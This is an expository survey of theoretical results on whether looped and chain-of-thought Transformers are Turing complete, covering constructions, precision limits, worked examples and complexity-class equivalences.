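String B is string A with the first and fifth symbols exchanged, and both of those positions have label 1. The two inputs therefore contain the same seven combinations of symbol and label in a different order. Unmasked attention sums contributions from all rows regardless of order, so each combination receives the same update in both cases, leaving aside rounding that depends on the order of addition. After any number of loops, the end marker therefore has the same numbers for both strings, although only string A is balanced. Adding more labels only postpones the problem to longer strings.

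Inputs are unlikely to reach this limit in practice, because a few dozen bits can label more positions than any computer can hold. The limit still matters for the theorem, which requires a single network that works at every length.

Relative positions solve the problem with a fixed number of weights. The network adds to each attention score a number that depends only on the signed distance between the two positions. One number for "one place to the left" and another for "one place to the right" are enough for a tape of any length. The 2018 feed-forward version has no such term, so adding it changes the model slightly. The convolutional version already has its window and needs only more loops and cells.

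### One tape cell per position

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, gives a complete construction, as a step towards a theorem about why networks with small weights favour simple functions. For any Turing machine, there is a looped Transformer with constant-precision weights that computes the same function. Each position in the network represents one tape cell and stores:

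- the symbol in the cell, as a list of bits of which exactly one is 1;
- a bit for whether the machine's head is at this cell, and if so, the machine's current state;
- two bits that mark the first and last cells.

Each loop simulates one step of the Turing machine. Two attention operations use relative positions to copy the symbol and state from the left and right neighbours into spare slots. A third copies the symbol and state at the machine's head to every cell. The feed-forward part then applies the transition table. For each pair of state q and symbol a, it has units that compute max(0, q + a − 1), which is 1 only when both bits are 1. Other units erase the old copies. Finally, the loop appends one blank cell at the right end.

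Adding 1 to a binary number shows the construction at work. The machine first moves its head to the last digit, then follows two rules:

| State | Reads | Writes | Moves | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry | 1 | 0 | left | Carry |
| Carry | 0 | 1 | stays | Done |

On 1011, which is eleven in binary, the cells change as follows. B marks the left end, and further blank cells to the right are not shown.

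| | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, Carry | blank |
| After one loop | B | 1 | 0 | 1, Carry | 0 | blank |
| After two loops | B | 1 | 0, Carry | 0 | 0 | blank |
| After three loops | B | 1 | 1, Done | 0 | 0 | blank |

In the first loop, cell 4 has the Carry bit and the bit for symbol 1, so its unit for that combination computes 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The unit's output weights subtract 1 from the slot for symbol 1 and add 1 to the slot for symbol 0. Cell 3 has copied the same two bits from its right-hand neighbour. The rule moves the head left, so the matching unit in cell 3 switches on that cell's head bit and Carry state. Cell 5 has also copied the bits, from its left-hand neighbour, but the rule does not move the head right, so cell 5's unit has no connection to switch on its head bit. Cell 2 has no state in either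 neighbour, computes 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, and does not change.

After three loops, the tape holds 1100, which is twelve in binary. A last sweep outputs the digits, one per loop. The third attention operation brings each output and the final halt signal to cell 0, where the network reads them.

The input 1111 needs an extra cell. The carry turns all four digits to 0 and reaches the end marker. A few more rules then change the first digit to 1 and write a 0 in the first blank cell, giving 10000. The weights are the same whether the number has four digits or four million.

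The network never runs out of blank cells because each loop adds one. An input of n symbols starts with n + 2 positions, and after t loops there are n + 2 + t, while the head has moved at most t cells from the left end. This answers the objection that nobody can choose the padding in advance, but it uses extra memory. On the 1,000 nested parentheses, the network would finish with 503,005 positions, although the machine never leaves the first 1,002. A network that appended a blank only when the head reached the last cell would use no more cells than the machine.

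Musat requires constant precision only for the weights and allows exact rational arithmetic for everything else, but a fixed number of bits is enough for the whole construction. Its weights are −1, 0 and 1, each attention operation has a single best match and so never takes an average, and the only numbers that arise are small integers.

Musat uses hard attention, but Bates's scaled softmax can replace it. The scaled softmax gives each non-matching cell a weight of about e^−9,999, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to exactly zero, so even a million such cells add nothing.

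The width is also fixed, at four times the number of tape symbols and states, plus one per output symbol, plus five. For the parentheses machine this is fewer than 60 numbers per cell for strings of any length, whereas Bates's version needs more as the computation gets longer. When Musat applies the construction to a universal machine, one set of weights can run any program placed on the tape.

*Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) reaches a similar result by representing the Turing machine as a queue machine, which reads from one end of its memory and writes to the other. The network can carry out each transition of the queue machine either by generating a token or by running its block once more, so L loops per token reduce the number of tokens by a factor of L. The network's numbers have constant size, and its context window grows with the memory the machine uses.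 The construction builds on Li and Wang's proof that a Transformer with constant-size numbers is Turing complete even if it attends only at fixed relative offsets.

### Inputs longer than the stack

The appendix to *Universal Transformers* also gives an example meant to show intuitively why depth must grow. Some functions require a network to process the input elements one after another. Dehghani and colleagues argue that, for such functions, a standard Transformer of any depth T will process some input of length N > T incorrectly.

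This reasoning applies to convolutional networks, which move information a fixed distance per layer. Attention has no such limit, and the paper's own introduction describes it as having an "effectively global receptive field".

A fixed stack of layers can therefore solve some problems on inputs of any length. One layer of hard attention can determine whether a string of a million bits contains a 1 by looking for a 1 and taking the leftmost of the best matches. Pérez and colleagues prove that a fixed Transformer without positional encodings can decide whether a string of any length has more a's than b's. Such a network can give each a the value 1 and each b the value −1, average them all, and check the sign. This requires precision that grows with the input, because the average for a string of length N may be as small as 1/N.

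The example holds if it covers only functions that need N sequential steps, but then it assumes its conclusion. Many tasks that seem to need one step per element need far fewer. Parity, for example, can be computed with a tree of pairwise comparisons. Svete and colleagues show that a looped Transformer of constant precision, with width and padding that grow with the input, can decide in about log N loops whether a path connects two points in a network of N points. Each loop can double the length of the paths already found, so ten loops are enough for 1,000 points, even if the shortest path has 999 links.

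The appendix's conclusion about a single pass still holds, though the circuit bound on parity is better evidence for it than the appendix's own example. The appendix is wrong to suggest that depth must exceed the number of tokens. For parity, depth needs to grow no faster than logarithmically with the number of tokens. For problems that appear to need far more sequential steps, theorists have mostly conjectures about how many loops a network must run.

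### Fixed weights, growing time and memory

The repaired claim is that one looped Transformer, with fixed weights, width and number format, can simulate a universal Turing machine. It needs one loop for each step of the machine and enough blank positions for the cells the machine uses, so only running time and memory grow with the problem.

An ordinary computer also has a fixed processor, typically with 64-bit words, and sorts a longer list by running for more cycles and using more memory. Siegelmann and Sontag's network needs longer numbers as its stacks grow, and an ordinary Transformer needs new weights for each layer it adds. The looped network needs neither longer numbers nor new weights. Its finite supply of positions limits it as finite memory limits a laptop, but adding positions or memory extends the computation without changing the program or the processor.

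## The case that an ordinary Transformer is already Turing complete

A 30-layer language model that writes 1,000 tokens before it answers applies 30,000 layers in sequence, using only 30 layers' worth of weights. The 2018 argument against a fixed stack is based on the number of operations in a single pass, so it does not apply to a model that writes a chain of thought. Since 2019, several groups have proved that such a model can simulate any Turing machine if it can write an unlimited number of tokens.

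The hard part of most of these proofs is finding the symbol under the Turing machine's head. A decoder cannot change a token after writing it, so it must work out the tape's current contents from a record of past steps. How it does this largely determines which of the network's resources have to grow.

### Recovering the tape from a list of moves

In *Attention is Turing Complete* (2021), Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic give a complete construction that they first announced in their 2019 paper on Transformers and Neural GPUs. It uses a one-layer encoder and a three-layer decoder. The encoder stores the input symbols under keys that give their positions. The decoder then writes one vector for each step of the Turing machine, containing the machine's current state, the symbol it is reading and the direction of its last move. Only finitely many such vectors exist, so each can be treated as a token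 from a finite vocabulary.

The three decoder layers divide the work as follows:

- The first layer takes the state and symbol from the latest vector and applies the transition table, which gives the next state, the symbol to write and the direction to move.
- The second layer works out the head's position. It gives every past step equal attention and averages the moves, counting +1 for right and −1 for left. After i + 1 moves the average is c/(i + 1), where c is the number of the cell under the head.
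- The third layer finds the last step at which the head was on that cell, and copies the symbol that the machine wrote there.

The third layer has to prefer steps at the right cell, and among those it has to prefer the most recent. Suppose the machine has just finished step i. Let c(j) be the head's cell at step j, and let e_k stand for 1/(k + 1). The network uses

```
query(i) = ( c(i+1)·e_i ,  e_i ,  e_i²/3 )
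key(j)   = ( e_j ,  −c(j)·e_j ,  e_j² )
score(j) = − | query(i) · key(j) |
         = − | e_i·e_j × ( c(i+1) − c(j) + e_i·e_j/3 ) |
```

Hard attention picks the highest score, which is the one closest to zero. If the head was on a different cell at step j, then c(i+1) and c(j) differ by at least 1, which keeps the score away from zero. If it was on the same cell, the difference is zero and only the small last term remains. That term shrinks as j grows, so hard attention picks the most recent visit to the cell.

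For example, on a one-symbol input, the machine starts on the blank cell 0, moves right to cells 1 and 2, and then moves left, right and left again. At step 5 it therefore reads cell 1, which the head has already visited twice.

| Step j | Head's cell | Distance of the score from zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2133 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.0033 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.0652 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.0008 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.0395 |

Step 3 has the score closest to zero, so the decoder copies the symbol that the machine wrote at step 3.

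Two cases need separate treatment. While the machine is still scanning its input, the decoder copies symbols from the encoder. When the head reaches a cell for the first time, the step that has just finished gets the best score. The head moves at every step, so it cannot have been on the new cell during that step, and the network therefore treats the cell as blank.

The weights do not change with the input, and the width is 2|Q| + 4|Σ| + 11 for a Turing machine with |Q| states and |Σ| symbols. A machine with six states and five symbols therefore needs 43 numbers per position, however long it runs.

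### Why the scores need more and more digits

The scores in the table are easy to tell apart because the run is short. At step 1,000, with the head on cell 500, the network adds and subtracts terms of about 0.0005 and must detect a remainder of about 3 × 10^−13. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers near 0.0005 are about 6 × 10^−11 apart, so rounding can hide the remainder. Pérez and colleagues therefore allow rational numbers of any length. They also show that numbers with on the order of log T bits are enough for a machine that runs for T steps.

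Pérez and colleagues conclude that a Transformer with fixed precision is not Turing complete, because with a fixed number of bits, positional encodings only enlarge the input alphabet. Without useful positions, their Transformer's output depends only on the proportion of each symbol in the input. It must treat aabb and aaabbb alike, so it cannot decide whether the number of a's is even. The argument assumes that each token carries an encoding of its own absolute position, and later constructions avoid it by using relative positions.

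In 2019, Pérez and colleagues wrote that their result and that of Dehghani and colleagues "do not contradict each other", because Dehghani and colleagues assume fixed precision, while the 2019 proof allows arbitrary precision. Pérez and colleagues add that the Universal Transformer was developed because trained Transformers fail in practice on inputs longer than those in training, and that the two approaches can be complementary.

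The two arguments also differ in the number of passes, which matters at least as much. A single pass through a fixed stack is not Turing complete even if the numbers grow polynomially long, as the operation count in the previous section shows. The Pérez construction uses longer numbers so that the decoder can find its place in the record, but it also runs the decoder once for each step of the machine, so its sequential computation grows with the running time, as it does in a looped network.

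### A decoder-only model with logarithmic precision

Unlike a current language model, the Pérez network has a separate encoder, scores positions by an absolute value and has no layer normalisation. Its positional encoding also includes the position number itself, which layer normalisation would rescale. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, adapt the construction to a decoder-only model, the usual design for language models. Each token in the model's chain of thought records the state the machine enters, the symbols it writes and the directions its heads move in a single step. Simulating a machine that runs for t steps takes t tokens, plus one for each symbol of its output.

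Their network also finds the head by averaging moves, which creates a matching problem. A token at position 10 that refers to cell 3 holds the average 3/10, while a token at position 50 that refers to the same cell holds 3/50. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with a device they call the layer-norm hash:

```
φ(x, y) = LayerNorm( x, y, −x, −y )
φ(3/10, 1/10) = φ(3/50, 1/50) = ( 0.671, 0.224, −0.671, −0.224 )
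```

Layer normalisation here rescales the four numbers to a vector of length 1, which removes the common factor of 1/10 or 1/50. The dot product of two hashes is exactly 1 when the cell numbers are equal and lower otherwise. The network can compute 1/i by averaging, over the tokens before position i, a value that is 1 for the start marker and 0 for every other token. The construction therefore works with or without positional encodings.

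The hash still needs precision that grows with the length of the run. For cells 3 and 4 the dot product is 0.997, which is easy to tell from 1. For cells 1,000 and 1,001 it is about 5 × 10^−13 below 1, which 32-bit numbers can't distinguish from 1 because the nearest one below 1 is 6 × 10^−8 away. Merrill and Sabharwal allow c × log(n + t) bits for an input of n tokens and a chain of t tokens, where c can be any constant.

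The architecture is close to an ordinary decoder, but each position attends only to earlier tokens and not to itself, the part of the state that is normalised can vary by layer, and attention averages over the best matches instead of using softmax.

Merrill and Sabharwal also prove limits in the other direction. A Turing machine can reproduce a chain of t tokens in roughly n² + t² steps, or with memory of order t + log n. From these bounds they work out what chains of different lengths can do:

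| Tokens in the chain | Problems the model can solve |
|---|---|
| Order log n | Only problems that need logarithmic memory |
| Order n | All regular languages, and nothing beyond linear space |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the class P |

The last row was, to their knowledge, the first exact match between a type of Transformer and a standard complexity class. Kolaitis and Sengupta report tighter limits for the first row when attention uses softmax. With order log n tokens, such a model stays inside TC^0 at logarithmic precision and inside AC^0 at constant precision, where it still cannot compute parity. With averaging attention and logarithmic precision, n + 1 tokens are enough to simulate any finite automaton, including the two-state automaton for parity.

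The chain never erases anything, so the model must read the whole record. On 1,000 nested parentheses, the machine described earlier takes 502,003 steps and uses 1,002 tape cells. The model needs a context window of about 503,000 tokens to imitate it, although almost all of those tokens describe symbols the machine has since overwritten.

### The context window as a queue

*Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) avoids both the growing numbers and the growing record. In the earlier proofs, the tape stays still and the network computes the head's position. Li and Wang instead move the tape past a fixed reading point, so their network doesn't need to count.

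Their construction uses a Post machine, which is a finite automaton with a queue. At each step the machine removes the symbol at the front of the queue, adds a symbol at the back, and may change state. A symbol copied from front to back eventually reaches the front again, so the queue can hold a Turing machine's tape as a ring. The Post machine takes one step to simulate the Turing machine's head moving right, but about s steps to simulate it moving left on a tape of s cells. The queue turns in only one direction, so a left move requires rotating nearly the whole ring.

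A context window of s tokens already behaves like a queue of length s, because each new token pushes the oldest one out. Li and Wang let each token stand for a pair, a tape symbol and a state. To write the next token, the network needs the symbol from the oldest token in the window and the state from the newest. One layer with one attention head is enough:

1. A relative positional encoding gives the oldest token in the window the value 2, the newest the value 1, and all others 0.
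2. The attention head picks the token with the highest value and copies its symbol to the newest position, which already holds the state.
3. The feed-forward part looks up this combination of symbol and state in the transition table and outputs the next pair.

If the input is shorter than the window, no token has the value 2 yet, so the head picks the newest token. The network detects this and writes blanks (#) until the window is full.

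A window of four tokens is enough to add 1 to the number three. The input is 1 1 0, which is three in binary with the lowest digit first. In state Carry, the machine turns a 1 into a 0 and stays in Carry, or turns a 0 into a 1 and switches to Copy. In state Copy, it copies digits unchanged and halts when it reads the blank.

| Token written | Oldest symbol | State in newest token | New symbol and state | Window afterwards, oldest first |
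|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | window not yet full | Carry | #, Carry | 1 1 0 # |
| 2 | 1 | Carry | 0, Carry | 1 0 # 0 |
| 3 | 1 | Carry | 0, Carry | 0 # 0 0 |
| 4 | 0 | Carry | 1, Copy | # 0 0 1 |
| 5 | # | Copy | #, Halt | 0 0 1 # |

The final window holds 0 0 1, which is four written with the lowest digit first. From the second token on, the head always reads the token three places before the newest one. In a window of 1,000 tokens, it would read the token 999 places back with the same learned weights.

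The network's width is eight more than the number of bits needed to store the state. The construction uses hard attention, but the best score always exceeds the next by at least 1, so the scaled softmax described earlier would also work.

### Window length equals memory

Li and Wang use the construction to prove an exact result. Let WINDOW[s(n)] be the set of yes-or-no problems that a Transformer with a constant number of bits can solve with a context window of order s(n), writing as many tokens as it needs. Let SPACE[s(n)] be the set of problems that a Turing machine can solve with order s(n) tape cells. Then, for any function s(n) that never decreases and is at least n,

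```
WINDOW[s(n)] = SPACE[s(n)]
```

The queue construction proves that a Transformer can compute with its window whatever a Turing machine can compute with a tape of similar length. Conversely, a Turing machine can simulate the Transformer by keeping the latest s(n) tokens on its tape and computing the next token in a workspace of similar size. It then adds that token, deletes the oldest, and repeats until the model would stop. Transformers with windows of polynomial length can therefore solve exactly the problems in PSPACE, those solvable with polynomial memory. Most researchers conjecture that some of these problems need more than polynomial time.

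For the nested parentheses, this window needs only about as many tokens as the machine has tape cells, roughly 1,000 instead of 503,000. If the construction simulates a universal Turing machine, a single set of weights can run any program placed in the prompt. Li and Wang point out that the program could even be a general search for algorithms, so the prompt doesn't have to describe a method for the particular task.

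The theorem depends on Li and Wang counting only the bits in learned parameters. They treat the positional encoding, which changes with the window length, as part of the architecture. Theorists disagree about whether a Transformer with such an encoding is still one fixed network, and the answer affects how the theorem fits with negative results for fixed finite-precision networks.

The encoding also requires knowing the memory bound in advance, as Li and Wang acknowledge in later work. No computable bound exists for a universal machine, because it would give a computable limit on halting times, which the previous section ruled out.

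### The price in tokens

Li and Wang's queue method uses up to about t × s tokens to simulate t steps on s tape cells, because each move to the left requires cycling the tape through the queue. For the nested parentheses, that is up to about 500 million tokens, compared with about half a million for Merrill and Sabharwal's method. The 2025 paper leaves open whether the token count can be reduced to order t without a longer window.

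Li and Wang's December 2025 follow-up, *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers*, comes close to that. They split the tape into two stacks at the head, as Siegelmann and Sontag did, and spread each stack over several queues of increasing size. The top of the stack sits in the smallest queue, which cycles quickly. When that queue fills or empties, the machine moves a block of symbols to or from the next queue.

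With 10,000 cells and four levels, the queue sizes are roughly proportional to 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Adding or removing a symbol takes about ten steps at the first level. A transfer at the second level takes about 100 steps but happens about once in ten operations, and a transfer at the third takes about 1,000 steps but happens about once in a hundred. Each level therefore adds about ten steps per operation on average, for a total of a few dozen, up to a constant factor. The single queue could need 10,000 steps per operation.

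In general, the number of tokens per machine step is of order s^(6k/K), where k is the number of tapes and K is the number of attention heads per layer times the number of layers. Each head reads one queue, always at the same distance. With K = 24 and a single tape, the exponent is 1/4, which is the four-level case above. Li and Wang put K at around 1,000 to 10,000 for modern language models. With K = 6,000 and two tapes, this factor is at most 2 for any memory up to 2^500 cells. It remains open whether a constant number of tokens per step is possible for every memory size, and whether ordinary training would find such a solution.

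Even at one token per step, simulating a Turing machine can be slow, because Turing machines are slow at many ordinary tasks. An ordinary computer can jump to any memory address in one step, whereas a Turing machine has to move there one cell at a time. Sorting n items takes order n log n steps on a computer and up to order n² log n on a Turing machine. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026) instead simulates a Word RAM, an idealised computer with numbered memory cells. After each instruction, the model writes the address and new value of any cell that changes, bit by bit.

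The model writes order w tokens for each instruction other than multiplication or division, where w is the number of bits in a memory address. No method that writes tokens from a fixed vocabulary can do better, since writing w bits takes order w tokens. Sorting a million items takes about 20 million instructions with addresses of about 24 bits, so the model writes roughly 500 million tokens, up to a constant factor. Simulating the same program through a Turing machine could take the square of 20 million, or 4 × 10^14, tokens.

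This version has fixed precision, but its width grows with log² of the run length. Li and colleagues also give two versions with fixed width and logarithmic precision. One passes a vector instead of a token from each step to the next, and the other adds a recurrent layer to the Transformer.

### Softmax with unlimited precision

None of the constructions so far uses softmax directly. In *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) note that every earlier proof of Turing completeness by chain of thought relied on hard attention. Softmax makes it difficult to find the position of a Turing machine's head, so they simulate a counter machine instead. A counter machine stores a few whole numbers and, at each step, can test whether a number is zero and add to or subtract from it. Counter machines are Turing complete, and they suit softmax because equal scores give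 equal weights, which lets attention measure how often a symbol has occurred.

Each token in the chain names the transition the machine just took. The network recalculates the counters at every step from the number of times each transition appears in the chain, instead of storing them. To check whether a string has an even number of a's, for example, the machine repeatedly subtracts 2 from the count. For six a's, the model writes the subtraction token three times, reaches 6 − 2 × 3 = 0, and accepts. For five a's, a third subtraction would give −1, so no rule applies and the model rejects.

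Without positional encodings, this works for every computable problem in which the order of the symbols does not matter, but it cannot recognise palindromes. With relative positional encodings, Jiang and colleagues prove Turing completeness for all languages. The model first writes blank tokens until the length of the sequence, written in binary, marks where a particular letter occurs in the input, then does the same for the next letter. For an input of 20 letters, the sequence exceeds two million tokens before the simulation starts.

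The result shows that softmax alone does not rule out universality, but the construction is far too slow to use. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) write in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* that the construction needs a number of tokens exponential in the machine's running time, and precision that grows in proportion to that time.

Jiang and colleagues also trained small models on five number problems, such as recognising primes, using inputs of up to 100 symbols. On inputs of 201 to 300 symbols, models with relative positional encodings scored 100% on the binary versions of all five, while models without them solved none. With numbers written as repeated letters, where the theory requires no positional encodings, accuracy stayed above 99%.

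### Softmax with 16-bit numbers

Brösamle and Eckstein take the opposite approach, keeping the numbers short and letting the network's depth and width grow with the logarithm of the longest run it must handle. Almost every number in their hard-attention network is −1, 0 or 1, and the network stores positions as binary digits spread over many numbers. It needs 20 such digits for runs of up to about a million tokens.

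The chain of thought has one token for each machine step, and after every 20 of these tokens the model writes the head's position in binary. To find the head at any later step, the model reads the last written position and adds the moves since then, one layer at a time. It then finds the last write to the cell at that position by binary search, which takes another 20 or so layers. The total number of tokens stays proportional to the machine's running time.

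They then replace hard attention with softmax. If the best score exceeds the next one by β, the softmax weights over n tokens differ from the hard-attention weights by at most 2n × e^(−β) in total. An extra feed-forward step rounds any value within 1/4 of −1, 0 or 1 back to that number, so a gap of about 16 is enough for a million tokens. In the constructions with logarithmic precision, the gaps between scores shrink as the sequence grows, so the same conversion would need very large weights.

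They calculate that rounding to bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, is safe for context windows of up to about 10^38 tokens. Rounding can break the earlier constructions at short lengths even with 32-bit numbers. However, each network has a maximum run length, and longer runs need deeper and wider networks. The theorem is therefore about a family of networks, while Li and Wang use the same learned weights at every length.

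Brösamle and Eckstein also consider a model that stops from time to time, writes a summary of the machine's tape, state and head positions, and continues from the summary alone. The context window then only has to match the machine's memory, as in Li and Wang's theorem, but the number of tokens is still proportional to the machine's running time. The depth and width grow with the logarithm of the memory instead of the logarithm of the running time.

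Brösamle and Eckstein tested the theory by training small models to imitate a search algorithm on very hard Sudoku puzzles. A six-layer model without summaries did badly on puzzles that needed up to 16,384 tokens. Using 32-bit instead of 16-bit activations made almost no difference, but adding two layers fixed the poor performance, as their theorems would suggest. A 12-layer model with summaries, trained only on puzzles that need at most 4,096 tokens, solved 99.96% of a sample of 10,000 test puzzles. It also solved 92 of the 100 hardest, which each take between one and nine million tokens. They caution that a proof that weights exist does not guarantee that training will find them, and note that Transformers are hard to train even on finite automata.

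## The case that no fixed finite-precision network is Turing complete

A looped Transformer with a width of 512 and 16-bit numbers stores one kilobyte per token. With 1,000 tokens it has about a megabyte of memory, however many times it loops. This memory limit is one reason to think that a network with fixed weights, width and precision cannot be Turing complete. A second reason comes from the arithmetic of attention, and it applies even to a model that can keep writing tokens.

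### The linear-space bound

Suppose a looped Transformer has width d and stores each number in b bits. On n tokens, its state between loops takes n × d × b bits. A Turing machine can simulate the network by keeping this state on its tape, with room for a second copy. To compute each new row, it scans the old rows twice, first to add up the exponentiated scores and then to add up the weighted values. It rounds as the network would, applies the feed-forward part and writes the new row into the second copy. After the last row, it copies the new state over the old one. Apart from the two copies, it needs only a few running totals and some counters of about log n bits. Since d and b are fixed, the tape it uses is proportional to n, so this is a linear-space machine. Li and Wang use the same kind of simulation to show limits on what a Transformer can compute with a given context window.

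The state can take at most 2^(ndb) values, so if every loop applies the same rule, the network must stop or start to cycle within that many loops, as a finite-precision recurrent network does. For the network above on 1,000 tokens, the limit is 2^8,192,000 loops. No computer could run that many, but in theory a linear-space machine can count loops up to the limit and so always determine whether such a network halts. No algorithm can do this for all Turing machines, so the network cannot simulate all of them.

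The Universal Transformer applies a slightly different rule in each loop, because its encoding P^t includes a signal that depends on the step number t. Two loops can therefore start from the same state and produce different results. If the network stores t in c bits, the state and the step number together can take at most 2^(ndb + c) values. A 32-bit counter multiplies the longest possible run by about four billion, but it adds only 32 bits of memory, however long the input.

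If t is exact and the network rounds only the sines and cosines, the signal may never repeat, because their period is irrational. The simulating machine must then store t, which takes log₂ t bits and still fits in linear space for up to exponentially many loops. The signal is also the same for every input, so the network cannot use it to store its own results.

The 2018 encoder is therefore at most a linear-space machine when it has no padding and stores everything, including the step number, in a fixed number of bits. The convolutional version can reach this bound if it runs for enough loops, because each row can store a fixed number of tape cells. The bound does not apply to a decoder that writes intermediate tokens, because each new token adds a row.

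Some problems need more than linear space. One is deciding whether a given Turing machine accepts its own description using at most n² tape cells, where n is the length of the description. Suppose a linear-space machine D could solve this problem. Then a machine E could run D on its input and give the opposite answer. E also uses linear space, so it uses fewer than n² cells on long enough inputs, and adding unused states to E makes its own description long enough. When E runs on its own description, it accepts exactly when D answers no, so D gives the wrong answer for E.

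Padding removes the linear bound, since n² blank tokens give the same network memory of order n². A looped decoder can also gain memory by caching what each position computes in each loop, which makes its memory proportional to the number of positions times the loop count. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* uses this cache to spread a machine's tape over the loops. With 10 loops per token, a tape of 10,000 cells needs a context window of 1,000 tokens, up to a constant factor. The learned weights stay fixed, but the window, the loop count, the positional encoding and the cache's starting contents all depend on the machine's memory limit. The paper also assumes that the cache already holds the input, and does not prove that the network would fill it correctly by reading a prompt.

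### One network for inputs of every length

A model that writes a chain of thought is not subject to the linear-space bound, but Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that it still cannot be Turing complete if its weights and number format stay fixed. Their model is a softmax-attention decoder that always outputs the highest-scoring token. It uses rotary positional encoding (RoPE), which rotates the comparison between a query and a key by an angle proportional to the distance between their positions.

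Qiao and colleagues require a single network, rather than a family of networks, to be correct at every length. The network may write any chain of thought, as long as the text after the last delimiter matches the Turing machine's output on every input for which the machine halts.

They describe most earlier proofs, including that of Pérez and colleagues, as results about families of networks. This reading is strict, because the Pérez network uses the same weights for every input and only the number of digits in its numbers grows.

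Qiao and colleagues' main theorem is that no finite-precision Transformer of the type they study can match a non-converging Turing machine on all inputs. They call a machine non-converging if there are three strings x, y and z such that it halts on x followed by any number of copies of y and then z, and gives a different output for each number of copies. A machine that does arithmetic is an example. If x is "1", y is "+1" and z is empty, the inputs 1+1, 1+1+1 and so on give the outputs 2, 3 and so on.

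Much simpler machines are also non-converging, such as one that copies its input, since longer strings have longer copies. The proof also implies that the network's answers to a yes-or-no question about strings of repeated a's must eventually become periodic as the string gets longer. The prime numbers follow no such pattern, so the network cannot determine for every string of a's whether its length is prime.

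### Why the network confuses long inputs

The proof combines two effects of rounding. The first is that the positional encoding repeats. Suppose the network keeps two decimal places, so that 2π becomes 6.28. An encoding with frequency 0.07 then rotates by 0.07 per position and wraps around at 6.28. In hundredths, the angle at distance r is the remainder when 7r is divided by 628, which first returns to zero at r = 628. Any other two-decimal frequency has a period that divides 628. With six decimals, the period is at most 6,283,184.

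Attention weights can also vanish. Qiao and colleagues treat any number above 10^q as infinite, where q is the number of decimal places, and any finite number divided by infinity as zero. With q = 2, the smallest positive number is 0.01 and the largest finite one is 100. If more than 10,000 positions have positive exponentiated scores, their sum exceeds 100 and becomes infinite. Softmax divides by this sum, so every weight becomes zero and the attention head outputs a zero vector.

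Now compare a very long sum of 1s with the same sum after removing C copies of "+1", where C is the period of the positional encoding. Each extra position in the longer input has more than 10,000 earlier twins, which hold the same numbers and have the same encoding relative to the end. For each attention head, there are two possibilities:

- The exponentiated scores of the extra positions all round to zero, so these positions contribute nothing.
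- Some extra position has a positive exponentiated score. Its twins then have the same score, and there are enough of them in both inputs to make the sum infinite, so the head returns zero for both.

Either way, the head produces the same result at the end of both inputs. The same reasoning applies to each layer in turn, so the network generates the same output for both inputs, token by token, and gives the same answer to two sums with different values.

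The proof also gives a length beyond which this must happen. For a 30-layer network with two decimal places of precision, that length is at most about 188 million copies of y. With six decimal places, it is about 2 × 10^20 copies, far more than any computer could store. A real network may fail much earlier for other reasons, but the theorem does not imply failure on any input that people would give the network.

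The overflow step also depends on Qiao and colleagues' rules for arithmetic. If a softmax added its terms one at a time in 32-bit floating point, a long sum of ones would stop growing at 2^24 instead of becoming infinite, and the proof would need a different argument for that step. Nowak and colleagues say it is an open question which assumptions about arithmetic best fit the language models in use. Li and Wang's result does not contradict the theorem, because their positional encoding changes with the length of the context window.

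### Results for unlimited precision

Qiao and colleagues also prove limits for exact arithmetic, using a different argument. In a fixed network of their type, attention scores stay within a fixed range, so no position among n can receive more than a constant times 1/n of the attention. In a network of L layers, changing one token before the last therefore changes the final scores by at most a constant times ln^(L−1)(n)/n. For three layers, the bound without its constant factor is 0.048 at 1,000 tokens and 0.0002 at a million. They also construct networks that reach the bound, so it is tight up to a constant factor.

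In arithmetic, by contrast, changing one digit of the input changes the answer. Suppose the network must always score its chosen token above the runner-up by some fixed margin. On long enough inputs, changing one digit cannot shift the scores by that much, so the network gives the same answer to two different problems. So no fixed network can do arithmetic at every length with a fixed margin, even with unlimited precision.

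A network that always picks the highest score does not need a margin. For this case, Qiao and colleagues prove that training has zero probability of producing a network that works at every length if two conditions hold. Training must yield a continuous distribution over weights, and the number of acceptable chains of thought for an input of n tokens must grow more slowly than about √n. Two inputs that differ in one digit get almost identical scores, so the network can separate them only if the constants it adds to its final scores fall within a narrow range, which shrinks to nothing as inputs get longer.

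These results have little bearing on deep networks at realistic lengths. With 30 layers, ln^29(n)/n stays above 1 until n reaches about 10^62. The results also don't rule out a hand-built network with exact arithmetic, such as Jiang and colleagues' softmax construction, and Qiao and colleagues list the general question as unsolved. Qiao and colleagues also point out that the results don't carry over to finite precision. A fixed number format allows only finitely many settings of the weights, so if even one setting worked, training could find it with nonzero probability.

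### A Transformer with external memory and tools

Qiao and colleagues then prove that finite-precision Transformers become Turing complete when they are part of an agent. Their agent has a memory that can hold a string of any length, one Transformer that determines whether to continue, another that carries out each step, and four simple tools that search, edit and check text. The tools are the same for every Turing machine. One Transformer can also fill both roles if a special symbol in the prompt selects the role.

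The memory holds the simulated machine's tape, with a code for the current state just before the symbol under the head. In each cycle, a tool finds this code and returns it with the symbols on either side. The Transformer writes a replacement, and another tool puts it back. The machine that adds 1 to a binary number shows how this works on 1011, which is eleven, once the head has reached the last digit:

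| Memory | Segment the tool returns | Replacement the Transformer writes |
|---|---|---|
| B 1 0 1 [Carry] 1 | 1 [Carry] 1 | [Carry] 1 0 |
| B 1 0 [Carry] 1 0 | 0 [Carry] 1 | [Carry] 0 0 |
| B 1 [Carry] 0 0 0 | 1 [Carry] 0 | 1 [Done] 1 |

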